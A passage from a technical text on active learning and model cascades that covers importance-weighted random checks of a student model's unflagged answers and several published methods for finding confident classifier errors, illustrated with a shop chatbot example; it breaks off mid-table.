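Most of these guarantees do not apply when the student cannot represent everything its teacher does. Suppose, for example, that the version-space method is used on inputs spread evenly over [0, 1]. The correct answer is + between 0.5 and 0.9 and − elsewhere, but the student can learn only rules that answer − below some threshold and + above it.

Suppose the student has a − label at 0.49 and a + label at 0.51. Every threshold that fits lies between them, so all of them give + at 0.95. The student therefore flags only inputs between 0.49 and 0.51. It answers the top 10 per cent of inputs wrongly and never escalates them. Step 1 of the proof fails because there is no h\* to keep in the version space.

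Unlike the student in Dasgupta and Hsu's example, this one already has the best threshold. Moving it away from 0.5 would only add errors, so a label at 0.95 couldn't improve the student's answers. The label could still help train the escalation rule. A rule that escalated everything above 0.9 would remove all these silent errors while sending the teacher a tenth of the inputs. That rule is also just a threshold, so two simple models, one for answering and one for escalating, can together handle a task that neither could handle alone.

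A correct label can even make the version-space student worse. If its first label from above 0.5 is for an input in the top 10 per cent, that label is −, and the student discards every threshold to the left of that input, including the best one. It then answers − to everything between 0.5 and 0.9, which is 40 per cent of all inputs, and again flags none of them. When inputs arrive at random, this happens in one run out of five.

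*Active Learning* presents a more cautious algorithm, A², for tasks where no hypothesis is perfect. A² gets labels for a random sample from the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree and uses them to calculate upper and lower limits on each hypothesis's error rate. It discards a hypothesis only if its lower limit is above another's upper limit, then repeats the process in the smaller region where the hypotheses that are left still disagree.

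A² is designed to reach an error rate within ε of the best in the class. When the best error rate, opt, is well above ε, the number of labels needed to find a threshold grows as opt²/ε². Here opt is 10 per cent, so reaching an error rate of 11 per cent takes about 100 labels, times a constant. The student would then reliably find a threshold near 0.5, but agreement among the surviving thresholds would no longer show that an answer is right, and the student would still be wrong on the top 10 per cent.

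A student that stores examples instead of fitting a threshold could do better. For inputs on a line, Plaut and colleagues divide the line into short stretches, ask the mentor once in each, and reuse that answer throughout the stretch. They halve any stretch that receives many inputs. With one setting, this method would need at most about 158,000 labels for a million inputs in the example. Total regret would be at most 0.006L if mistakes close to 0.5 and 0.9 do almost no harm.

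### How far neural networks come

No one can list every set of weights that lets a neural network fit its labels, and the network's confidence is a poor substitute for that list. The missed clusters in the news archives showed this, and Cohn and colleagues had met the same failure in 1994. They trained a small network to recognise points inside two separate triangles and asked for labels where its output was uncertain. In one run, the first random sample missed one of the triangles, and so did ten rounds of queries.

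The network's output reflects the uncertainty under one set of weights, but the region of uncertainty depends on how all the sets of weights that fit the training data differ. Standard training worsens this mismatch because it tends to draw sharp boundaries through areas where the network has no labels.

Cohn and colleagues proposed training two networks on the same labels, pushing one to answer "no" and the other to answer "yes" wherever the labels allow it. The method adds random unlabelled points to the training data, marked "no" for the first network and "yes" for the second, and gives them less weight than the real labels. The learner then requests labels for inputs on which the two networks disagree. It should therefore query areas without labels, even where an ordinary network would be confident.

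On the triangles, this method gave consistently lower error than random sampling or the confidence rule. When predicting whether an electric power system was secure, networks trained on 2,500 examples had a 4.21 per cent error rate if the method had chosen 2,000 of them, compared with 4.82 per cent if all were chosen at random.

The two networks don't guarantee that an unflagged input is right, because they cover only part of the region of uncertainty and can agree on an input that the labels leave open. Covering more than the region would be safe, but for a large network it would mean escalating nearly everything, because some set of weights can fit the labels and give almost any answer on other inputs. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that with complex models the region may span all inputs until the task is already well learned. Ensembles are also unsafe, since a few networks trained in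 similar ways can share an error that other networks that fit the labels wouldn't make.

Asking a language model whether it knows the answer does not provide a KWIK guarantee. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases.

### What an operator can check

The shop can test some of these assumptions. It can check the labels by sending the teacher the same question twice, or the same question in different words. Contradictory answers prove that some labels are wrong, although a teacher that always makes the same mistake would pass. The shop also needs to record when its returns policy changes, because a label that was right in March may be wrong in April, and the version-space proof allows no wrong labels.

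Local generalization is harder to test. The shop could take pairs of questions that its similarity measure rates as close, get the teacher's answer to each, and estimate the harm of swapping the answers. A single pair, such as a voucher question and a gift-card question, could show that the assumption fails. But a sample of harmless pairs can't show that the rest are harmless, and the theorem requires the assumption to hold for every pair.

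The obvious test of realizability is whether the student can fit all the labels in the aggregated dataset. If it can't, some labels are wrong, the training has failed, or the task is beyond the student. A perfect fit is only weak evidence of realizability, because a large network may memorise the labels and a small one may have received only labels it can fit. The threshold student, for example, fits its labels at 0.49 and 0.51 perfectly, but it never escalates the input at 0.95, whose label would show that no threshold fits.

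## Labelling a random share of the unflagged inputs

The threshold student never learns that its answer with 0.95 confidence is wrong, because its rule never sends that input to the teacher. A *random check* sends some inputs to the teacher by chance, regardless of the escalation rule. The shop could keep its threshold of 0.9 and also send the teacher a random 1 per cent of the questions that score above it. Eventually, some of these would be about gift cards, however confident the student was. The strict shop and the generous shop would then collect different labels, and their students would no longer be identical.

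The new training data would still over-represent escalated questions. If the student escalates 20,000 of 100,000 questions in a round, labelling a random 1 per cent of the rest adds 800 labels. Escalated questions then make up 96 per cent of the round's labels but 20 per cent of the questions customers ask.

### A weight for every label

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) corrects this imbalance by giving more weight to labels that the learner was unlikely to collect. The method handles inputs one at a time.

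1. An input x_t arrives.
2. A rule sets the probability p_t of asking for its label. The rule may use the input itself and everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability p_t.
4. On heads, the teacher labels the input, and the learner stores the input, the label y_t and an *importance weight* of 1/p_t. On tails, the learner stores nothing.
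5. The learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest weighted loss on all the stored examples, then takes the next input.

The shop needs only two probabilities. A flagged question has p = 1 and a weight of 1. An unflagged question has p = 0.01, so if the teacher labels it, it gets a weight of 100 to represent itself and 99 similar questions that the teacher didn't label.

The weighted estimate of a hypothesis's loss after T inputs is

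L_T(h) = (1/T) Σ_t (Q_t / p_t) · ℓ(h(x_t), y_t)

where Q_t is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and ℓ is the loss on one input, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the teacher overrules the student on 6,000 of the 20,000 flagged questions and on 12 of the 800 random checks. The student's estimated error rate over all questions is then (6,000 + 12 × 100) / 100,000, or 7.2 per cent. Leaving out the weights would give 6,012 / 20,800, or 28.9 per cent, because hard questions dominate the labels. The 12 errors also provide a figure that the loop can't otherwise supply, an estimate of 1,200 wrong answers among the 80,000 unflagged questions.

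The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over the coin tosses. An input contributes ℓ/p_t with probability p_t and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is

p_t × (ℓ / p_t) + (1 − p_t) × 0 = ℓ

which is what it would contribute if the teacher labelled everything. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, show that this works for any way of setting the probabilities, as long as none of them is 0 and the coin toss doesn't depend on the label it might reveal. The shop can therefore change its threshold or its checking rate every round, provided it records the probability that applied to each question.

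If p_t is 0, the input contributes nothing to the estimate even when the student gets it wrong, and no weight can make up for that. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that, when a learner chooses from a fixed pool, the estimate falls short on average by the total loss on the inputs it can never choose, divided by the size of the pool. If 500 of the shop's 100,000 answers were wrong gift-card answers with no chance of being checked, its estimate would be half a percentage point too low, however many other labels it bought. Their remedy, which works with any selection rule, is to pick an input uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follow the rule.

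### What the theorem promises, and at what price

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford prove that random checks let a learner escape the trap that caught Dasgupta and Hsu's student. Suppose that the learner has a finite class of |H| hypotheses and that every p_t is at least some p_min above 0. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted estimate for every hypothesis in the class is within

(√2 / p_min) × √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T )

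of its true loss. This margin shrinks to 0 as T grows, so the learner converges on the best hypothesis in its class, a property known as *consistency*. Unlike the version-space method, this one doesn't need a realizable task.

Even the best hypothesis in a small student's class may get gift-card questions wrong, though the estimate will now include those errors. "True loss" measures disagreement with the teacher's labels, so a mistake the teacher always makes goes undetected. The theorem also assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

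A small p_min makes the bound very loose. With a million hypotheses and 95 per cent confidence, guaranteeing a margin of one percentage point requires about 350,000 inputs if the teacher labels all of them, and 3.5 billion if p_min is 0.01. The bound is pessimistic because its proof uses only the largest value a single term can take. The 2010 analysis also uses the variance of the terms, and the number of inputs it requires grows roughly as 1/p_min instead of 1/p_min². At a checking rate of 1 per cent, it requires about 100 times as many inputs as when the teacher labels everything, but the teacher may label as few as one in 100 of them.

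The variance comes from the weights. An unflagged question that the student gets wrong contributes 100 to the sum with probability 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The average is 1, as it should be, but the variance is 99. If the shop checked only one question in 10,000, the variance would be 9,999. Even at 1 per cent, the 12 errors in the example could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of unflagged errors runs from about 600 to 2,100.

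A very large weight on one input can also make the trained classifier worse. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) built a dataset with two dense clusters inside a wide ring of scattered outliers, each with the opposite label to its nearest cluster. They used a linear model to select inputs for labelling, with importance weights, and then trained a classifier with curved boundaries on the weighted inputs. For some densities of outliers, this classifier did consistently worse than when trained on randomly chosen inputs, and in many runs the cause was one outlier with a very large weight. They had to tune the data to get this effect, and it didn't appear with two simpler classifiers.

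Their more general objection is that weights restore the proportions of the data but not its detail. Five gift-card questions, each weighted 100, count as much as 500 questions but still contain only five wordings. This matters when the shop replaces its student with a different kind of model. The 2010 paper presents its weighted labels as reusable because they give an unbiased error estimate for any model. Van Tulder and Loog reply that every selective method leaves some areas with few examples, and that a model that depends on those areas would learn more from a random sample.

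### Do weights matter in a neural network?

Importance weights affect which mistakes a model makes when it can't avoid them all. A large neural network can often fit every label in its training data, so there may be no mistakes for the weights to affect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave about the same result as no weighting.

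Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Operators usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so the weights would still affect a briefly trained student, by an amount that depends on when training stops. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) preserved some of the effect, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton object that relying on L2 regularisation makes operators adjust an unrelated setting to get the weighting they want.

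Later work explains why the effect fades. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. If a boundary can separate the two classes completely, long training on the usual losses moves a linear model towards the boundary with the widest margin, and extra copies of an example don't change where that is. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that the weights affect only how fast the model gets there. The model approaches this boundary very slowly, with the remaining distance shrinking in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so weights can still influence training of a realistic length. When no boundary separates the classes, the weights permanently affect the solution.

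Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that importance weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. The logistic and cross-entropy losses fall off exponentially as a model becomes more confident in a correct answer. With a loss that falls off more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9 per cent higher than with weighted cross-entropy. In the case they analyse theoretically, the best weight was the cube of the ratio between the two class sizes, which is more extreme than the standard weight.

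Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved linear regression but made a neural network of about 80,000 parameters slightly worse at recognising handwritten digits. They trace this to two biases that partly cancel. Training on hard inputs makes the model's error look higher than it is, and overfitting makes it look lower. Weighting removes only the first bias, which then no longer offsets the second.

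In an escalation loop, if the student is too small to fit all its labels, the weights help to determine where it loses accuracy. A student that can fit every label benefits mainly from having some gift-card labels at all. Byrd and Lipton also found that leaving examples out of the training set did change their networks' predictions. The shop could use this by keeping only one in 100 of its flagged labels. The remaining 200 and the 800 random checks would together form an ordinary random sample of customers' questions, but the shop would be discarding 19,800 labels it had paid for.

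### The price of 200 labels

In the earlier example, the student got 500 gift-card questions wrong each round and needed 200 labels to learn the right answer. If it flags none of these questions, all 200 labels must come from random checks. The table shows how long that takes at three checking rates, with 80,000 unflagged questions per round.

| Share of unflagged questions checked | Checks per round | Gift-card labels per round | Rounds to reach 200 labels | Wrong gift-card answers that reach customers by then |
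|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 800 | 5 | 40 | 19,800 |
| 5 per cent | 4,000 | 25 | 8 | 3,800 |
| 10 per cent | 8,000 | 50 | 4 | 1,800 |

Each row adds up to 32,000 checks, or 160 for every gift-card label. Correcting this blind spot therefore takes the same number of checks at each rate, but a lower rate spreads them over more rounds, during which more customers get a wrong answer. A lower rate does save money on rounds in which there is nothing to find. At 1 per cent, the checks add only 4 per cent to the teacher's workload.

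The student may not need all 200 labels to come from checks. At a rate of 1 per cent, the first round has an over 99 per cent chance of including at least one gift-card label. If a few such labels start the kind of recovery that Tomanek and colleagues saw, the student will need only a handful of rounds instead of 40.

Jethava (2019), in *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning*, varied the share of inputs chosen at random on 22 datasets. Each learner began with 100 labels, split equally between two classes regardless of their true proportions, and then received 900 more. Choosing 5 per cent of inputs at random and the rest by uncertainty gave higher average accuracy than pure uncertainty sampling on 18 datasets and lower accuracy on two, though many of the differences were tiny. On a dataset of forest types, where uncertainty sampling did worst, choosing 5 per cent at random recovered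 less than a third of the accuracy lost relative to fully random selection. Accuracy there was 55.4 per cent with no random choices, 59.8 per cent with 5 per cent of them and 69.5 per cent when every choice was random.

Dasgupta and Freund (2023), in *Active learning using region-based sampling*, go much further and make one random query for every query in a doubtful area. They do this because, without assumptions about how smoothly labels vary, the correct answer can change within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, so the learner can never be certain that it has the right answer for any point. They chose the one-to-one ratio for simplicity, and it would double the shop's bill.

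### Checks that fade away

Operators may want to cut back on random checks as the student improves, much as Nie and colleagues let β shrink in their cascade. Suppose that the chance of a check starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent with each input. The expected number of checks, over any length of time, is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

and half of them fall within the first 69 inputs. A group that makes up 0.1 per cent of inputs can expect 0.1 of a check in the whole life of the service, so there is about a 90 per cent chance that the teacher never labels a single member through these checks. The consistency theorem no longer applies either, since the probabilities have no lower limit above 0.

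A slower decline isn't necessarily enough. The table compares four schedules over the first million inputs.

| Chance of checking input number t | Expected checks | Expected checks of a group with 0.1 per cent of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1, falls by 1 per cent each time | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.01 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 2 |
| Always 1 per cent | 10,000 | 10 |

With the 1/t schedule, the expected number of checks grows without limit, so the teacher would eventually label something from every group. But the number grows so slowly that no real service would run long enough for that to happen. Early checks also test only early versions of the student, and they miss any kind of question that customers start asking later.

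The probability can safely fall if it depends on evidence instead of the passage of time. In the 2010 algorithm, the learner finds two hypotheses for each new input x: the one with the lowest weighted error so far, and the best one that gives x the opposite answer. If G is the difference between their errors and k counts the inputs so far, the chance of asking for a label is roughly

min{ 1, (1/G² + 1/G) × C log k / (k − 1) }

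where C is a constant. If no label bears on gift cards, a hypothesis with the opposite gift-card policy fits the labels equally well. G is then 0 and the learner asks for a label with certainty, even if its preferred hypothesis would answer with confidence. The probability falls only as labels count against the alternative.

This is hard to do with a neural network, because it requires training a second model for every question. With a flexible network, G would also be close to 0 for nearly every new input, so the learner would escalate nearly everything, as it would under the version-space method. With a less flexible student, if the best error rate in its class is η, any learner needs about ηT labels in the worst case to match the accuracy that labelling all T inputs would give. For an error rate of 5 per cent and a million inputs, that is 50,000 labels, up to a constant factor.

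### Reading a falling escalation rate

A retrained student that escalates half as many questions as before may have become more accurate or only more confident. Checking a random sample of its unflagged questions can show which. In this made-up comparison, the shop checks 1 per cent of the unflagged questions.

| | First student | Second student, if better | Second student, if only more confident |
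|---|---|---|---|
| Questions escalated, of 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Random checks | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Errors the checks find | 12 | 9 | 27 |
| Estimated unflagged errors | 1,200 | 900 | 2,700 |

Finding 27 errors would be a strong warning, but finding 9 instead of 12 would be weak evidence of improvement, since a difference of three could easily be due to chance. To compare the two students at equal coverage, the shop can rank each student's questions by confidence and count only the checked questions in the top 80,000.

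If n checks find no errors, the rule of thumb given earlier puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 800 checks, that is 0.375 per cent, which still allows for 300 wrong answers among 80,000. Jethava uses the same reasoning in the other direction, to find how many random draws a learner needs to hit a pocket of confident errors. If the pocket holds a share q of the inputs, a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit takes

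n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

draws. The 500 gift-card questions are 0.625 per cent of the unflagged ones, so the shop would need 478 checks.

Each new student needs new checks. The operators also can't use old checks to choose between candidates for the next student unless they hold some labels back from training.

The doubts about weighting examples when training neural networks don't apply to measuring a finished student. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting for evaluation even where they advise against it for training.

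### Rare and costly mistakes

An average error rate can be low while a few of the errors do serious harm. Suppose that 8 of the 80,000 unflagged questions in each round ask whether a food hamper contains nuts, and the student wrongly says no every time. These errors add 0.008 percentage points to the overall rate, far too little for any estimate here to detect. A 1 per cent check misses all eight in 92 per cent of rounds, and on average about 100 customers would get the wrong answer before the teacher first saw the question. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one in a given round, the shop would need to check 31 per cent of its unflagged questions, or about 25,000.

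The shop would do better to check some kinds of input more often than others. For example, it could send the teacher every question that mentions an allergy, which would take eight extra calls, and keep the rate at 1 per cent for the rest. The weights keep the overall estimate unbiased. Farquhar and colleagues prove that choosing inputs in proportion to their loss is ideal and would make the estimate exact with any number of labels. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but operators often know which subjects are dangerous. Checking those subjects more often doesn't help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

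If most errors are expensive, even a well-checked cascade may not be worth running. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* puts a price on each error and argues that above some critical price, sending every query straight to the large model costs less overall than a cascade. This assumes the large model is more accurate than the small one.

### Thresholds in recent cascades

Much recent work on language-model cascades aims to improve the signal used to decide when to escalate. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes AutoMix, in which the small model assesses its own answer and escalates if it rates the answer poorly. It also describes a system in which a separate classifier reads each of the small model's answers and escalates the ones it rates as low in quality.

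*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a probe, a simple predictor that reads the small model's internal activity before the model writes its answer. The probe estimates the chance that the small model will succeed. Every query with an estimate below a threshold τ goes to the larger model, and no other query does. In one experiment, a cascade of this kind matched the larger model's accuracy of 91.2 per cent at 17 per cent lower cost. The paper also reports results for sending queries to models at random, but it uses them as a baseline for the cascade, not to check the answers that the small model keeps.

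*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) calls one popular signal, the spread of a model's probabilities over the next token, "blind" in small models. It also tests alternatives, including *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies between several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy should flag questions on which the student is guessing. But a student that has learned the wrong gift-card policy would give the same wrong answer each time, so its semantic entropy would be low and the question would not be flagged.

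Of the systems in earlier sections, the cascade of Nie and colleagues and the robots of Luijkx and colleagues make random checks. These checks are easy to add to a threshold cascade. For each query, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and escalates if the confidence score is below τ or the number is below 0.01. It must also store the query's probability of being escalated, because the operators need it to calculate the weight.

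## Searching for confident errors

The shop needed 160 random checks for every gift-card label, and rarer errors take more. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier recognises 95 per cent of those pages, a person checking at random has to read about 20,000 pages to find one that it wrongly passed as harmless.

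Researchers have therefore looked for ways to target the checks at confident mistakes. They call a confident mistake an *unknown unknown* and a mistake made with low confidence a *known unknown*. In an escalation loop, the unknown unknowns are the errors that the student doesn't flag.

### Paying people to find mistakes

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a paid game. Workers recruited online looked for web pages that would fool either a hate speech classifier or an adult content classifier. They earned 1 cent for every five pages submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Trusted judges decided the right answers.

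The researchers revised the rules several times. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to find out whether a page had counted, so the researchers let them see the classifier's output immediately. Most of the pages workers then submitted were harmless ones that the classifier had called hateful. These errors are easy to find but matter less to advertisers. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In the final version, one task accepted only offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless, a separate task covered the opposite mistake, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

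Of the pages that workers submitted in the game, 27 per cent exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier and just over 25 per cent exposed one in the adult-content classifier. In a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores, the figures were 9 and 16 per cent. This comparison overstates the game's advantage, because workers saw the classifier's label before deciding whether to submit a page, and the rates exclude the pages they tried but did not submit. The kinds of error are more informative than these rates. A quarter of the errors from the game were offensive pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100 per cent confidence, whereas most of the errors in the sample were near misses.

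The errors found in the game also had something in common. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on these errors alone to tell offensive pages from harmless ones. It did well on errors from the game that it hadn't trained on, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. It did badly on errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those did badly on the game's errors.

The shop could run the same game by paying people to get its student to make a false promise with a score above 0.9. Someone might eventually ask about gift cards, but only if the idea occurs to them. Vandenhof (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gives workers a starting point by learning simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, then asking workers to find a case that breaks one. A rule such as "if the customer wants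 to return a card, promise a refund" would lead workers fairly directly to the shop's mistake.

### White dogs and a bandit

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) use an algorithm to choose what to check. In their example, a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs that show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then call every white dog a cat with high confidence.

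The search needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, not its weights or training data. It takes inputs that the classifier confidently assigned to one *critical class*, such as "cat", and groups those with similar features and confidence scores. Each group has a short description, such as a few words that all its texts contain. Finding the best grouping is computationally hard, so a greedy algorithm adds one group at a time, favouring descriptions that cover many inputs not yet in any group.

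The second stage treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a set-up known as a *multi-armed bandit*. A query is worth 1 if it reveals an error and 0 if it doesn't, minus a charge for the labeller's time. The algorithm queries one random input from each group, and from then on picks the group i with the highest value of

ū_i + √(2 ln N / N_i)

Here ū_i is the average value of the queries in group i, N_i is the number of those queries, and N is the total number of queries over all groups. The second term is large for groups with few queries, so the algorithm keeps returning to them in case their first results were unlucky. Each query removes an input from its group, so old results become out of date. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each result's weight by the group's current size divided by its size when the query was made.

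Lakkaraju and colleagues created confident errors in four datasets:

| Data | How the confident errors arose |
|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | Training left out some subgroups of negative sentences |
| 10,000 sentences about films, subjective or objective | Training left out some subgroups in the same way |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews, positive or negative | Training used reviews of electronics, and the test used reviews of books |
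| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Training used only black dogs and cats that weren't black |

They counted a prediction as confident if its score was above 0.65 and allowed the search to query 20 per cent of them. That is a generous budget, which for the shop would mean 16,000 queries in a round.

Errors were more concentrated in these groups than in random groups of the same sizes. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they were spread, was about 32 to 37 per cent lower. With these groups, the bandit came closer than the other selection rules to the best possible sequence of queries on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the Amazon reviews, a standard bandit did slightly better. The full method also beat querying at random, querying the least confident predictions, and querying the inputs least like the training data. On the photographs, it queried every image in a group of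 white chihuahuas but few in a group of white cats, which the classifier usually got right.

### What the bandit needs

Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions that the method depends on. Errors must cluster rather than occur at random, and the available features must distinguish the clusters from other inputs. If the features can't do that, no search will find errors more reliably than choosing inputs at random would.

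Suppose the grouping divides the shop's 80,000 unflagged questions into 160 groups of 500, one of which consists of all the gift-card questions, and the student gets those wrong and everything else right. The bandit will find a gift-card error in its first 160 queries. Its formula then makes it revisit each of the other groups eight or nine times, so it needs about 1,600 queries to collect 200 gift-card labels, while random checks would need 32,000. But if the gift-card questions were spread evenly, with about three in each group, no group would stand out for its errors, and the bandit would do no better than random checks.

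Gift-card questions should be easy to group because they contain the words "gift card". Other mistakes aren't tied to particular words. Suppose the returns policy changed in March and the student applies the new rules to older orders too. If customers don't mention when they ordered, the questions it gets wrong look just like those it gets right. Grouping by text alone would spread the errors across groups, but grouping by order date would reveal them.

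### More than one blind spot

The bandit earns as much for its fiftieth white chihuahua as for its first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this encourages it to stay where it first succeeds. In their version of the cats-and-dogs experiment, most of the first five errors that an ideal bandit policy found were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. They propose to score a set of discovered errors S by how well it covers all the confident predictions:

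U = Σ_x c_x · max_{q in S} sim(x, q)

where c_x is the classifier's confidence on input x and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and a discovered error q. A second error next to a known one adds little, while the first in an unexplored area adds a lot. At each step, their algorithm queries the input with the highest expected gain, using its estimate of how common errors are in each cluster.

This search scored 24 to 46 per cent higher than the bandit on the same four kinds of data. On average, it reached 60.9 per cent of the score of a search given the location of every error. Both comparisons use the coverage score, which the bandit wasn't designed to maximise.

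Finding varied errors suits Bansal and Weld's purpose, which is to show a user where a purchased classifier fails. Retraining also needs many examples of each kind of error. If the student needs 200 labels to learn the gift-card policy, a search that moves on after one or two will find the problem but won't collect enough labels to fix it. The shop could use a coverage search to discover that the student gets gift-card questions wrong, then send the teacher every question that mentions gift cards.

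### Errors that the score already predicts

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, raise a more basic objection. A classifier that gives a score of 0.7 should be wrong 30 per cent of the time. A search that queries predictions just above 0.65 will find plenty of errors without learning anything that the scores didn't already imply. They measure success by the *standardized discovery ratio*,

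(errors found) / Σ_q (1 − c_q)

where the sum runs over all the inputs queried. A ratio of 1 means that the search found as many errors as the scores predict.

The ratio of actual to predicted errors separates two problems that the shop might confuse. If the student answers 1,000 assorted questions with a score of 0.9 and gets 100 wrong, the ratio is 1, and the operators accepted those errors when they set the threshold. If it answers 500 gift-card questions with a score of 0.99 and gets them all wrong, the scores predict only 5 errors and the ratio is 100. Raising the threshold slightly would send the assorted questions to the stronger system, but not the gift-card questions.

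Their own search borrows from *facility location*, the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. Each discovered error earns a reward of log(1/(1 − c)), which is about 1.2 at a confidence of 0.7 and 4.6 at 0.99. The search subtracts the average distance from every input to the nearest discovered error, which favors errors that are spread out. On two datasets, where the classifiers were most overconfident at fairly low scores, it found errors about as efficiently as the earlier methods. On the other two it usually did better. Its median ratio on the cats and dogs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit.

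Maurer and Bennette also reran the coverage search on 1,000 random samples from each of Bansal and Weld's datasets. Querying the least confident predictions gave a higher coverage score every time, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. The coverage formula gives credit for errors near confident predictions, so a search can score well by collecting many easy, low-confidence errors. This is a serious weakness for an escalation loop, which already sends low-confidence inputs to the teacher.

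### Confidence that breaks easily

A classifier may be confident for a fragile reason. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, look for such cases by altering each image until the classifier changes its answer. They define

adversarial distance = change needed for this image − usual change needed at the same confidence

and query the images with the lowest values. A photograph that the classifier calls a cat with 95 per cent confidence, but calls a dog after an unusually small change, is a good candidate. Calculating the distance takes many runs of the classifier but no labels, which suits a cheap student and an expensive teacher.

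They tested the search on three image datasets, using classifiers whose confidence they had first recalibrated. On the cat and dog images, where training had excluded black cats, the first 20 queries found four times as many errors as the confidence scores predicted. After 50 queries the ratio was still above 2. The ratio stayed close to 1 for the bandit, the coverage search and random checks. The first errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, so they pointed to the gap in the training data.

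In the same experiment, all the methods, including random checks, spread their queries about equally widely, which is another reason to doubt that the bandit gets stuck. But the experiment covers only images, where small changes to pixels are easy to make and measure. For the shop's student, someone would have to decide what counts as a small change to a question, and even an edit as small as replacing "voucher" with "gift card" can reverse the right answer.

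### Retraining on the finds

Finding errors helps an escalation loop only if retraining can use them. Attenberg and colleagues leave such retraining to later work and warn that adding many extreme mistakes to the training data can badly damage some models. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest retraining but don't try it.

*Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a loop of this kind for detecting hate speech. Over four rounds, trained annotators wrote and labelled new entries, including difficult variations. Models trained on the later rounds did better on test sets, including the separate HateCheck suite, and annotators found them harder to trick.

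Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, retrain an image classifier that has seen only three of the six kinds of object it will meet. In each round:

1. The classifier labels 1,000 test images.
2. People describe the same images in words.
3. For each confident prediction, the algorithm compares which other images look similar to the classifier and which have similar descriptions.
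4. It picks the images where the two disagree most, collects labels for them and adds them to the training set.
5. The classifier retrains, and the next round begins with fresh test images.

They report that the classifier became more accurate and that its confidence fell on many of the mistakes it still made. The lower confidence also helps an escalation loop, which sends low-confidence mistakes to the teacher. However, describing an image takes more work than labelling it, and the experiment used existing descriptions. The unfamiliar objects also made up half of the test images, so finding them was far easier than finding gift-card questions.

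### Writing new examples around a blind spot

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, had a stronger model or a person write new training examples for two students, BERT and the larger Llama 2 7B. An automatic attack swapped words or introduced misspellings in texts, without changing the right answer, until the student made a mistake. For a sample of the confident mistakes, GPT-3.5 or a paid participant suggested what had gone wrong and a different weakness the student might also have, then wrote a labelled example for each suggestion. These examples added 2 per cent to the training set, and the student retrained on the enlarged set.

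The table gives the number of confident errors on test texts after the word-swapping attack. "Relabelling" means retraining on the discovered mistakes themselves, with correct labels.

| Task and student | Before | Relabelling | Examples by GPT-3.5 | Examples by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning or not, BERT | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| Same meaning or not, Llama 2 | 301 | 277 | 149 | 144 |
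| Film reviews, BERT | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| Film reviews, Llama 2 | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
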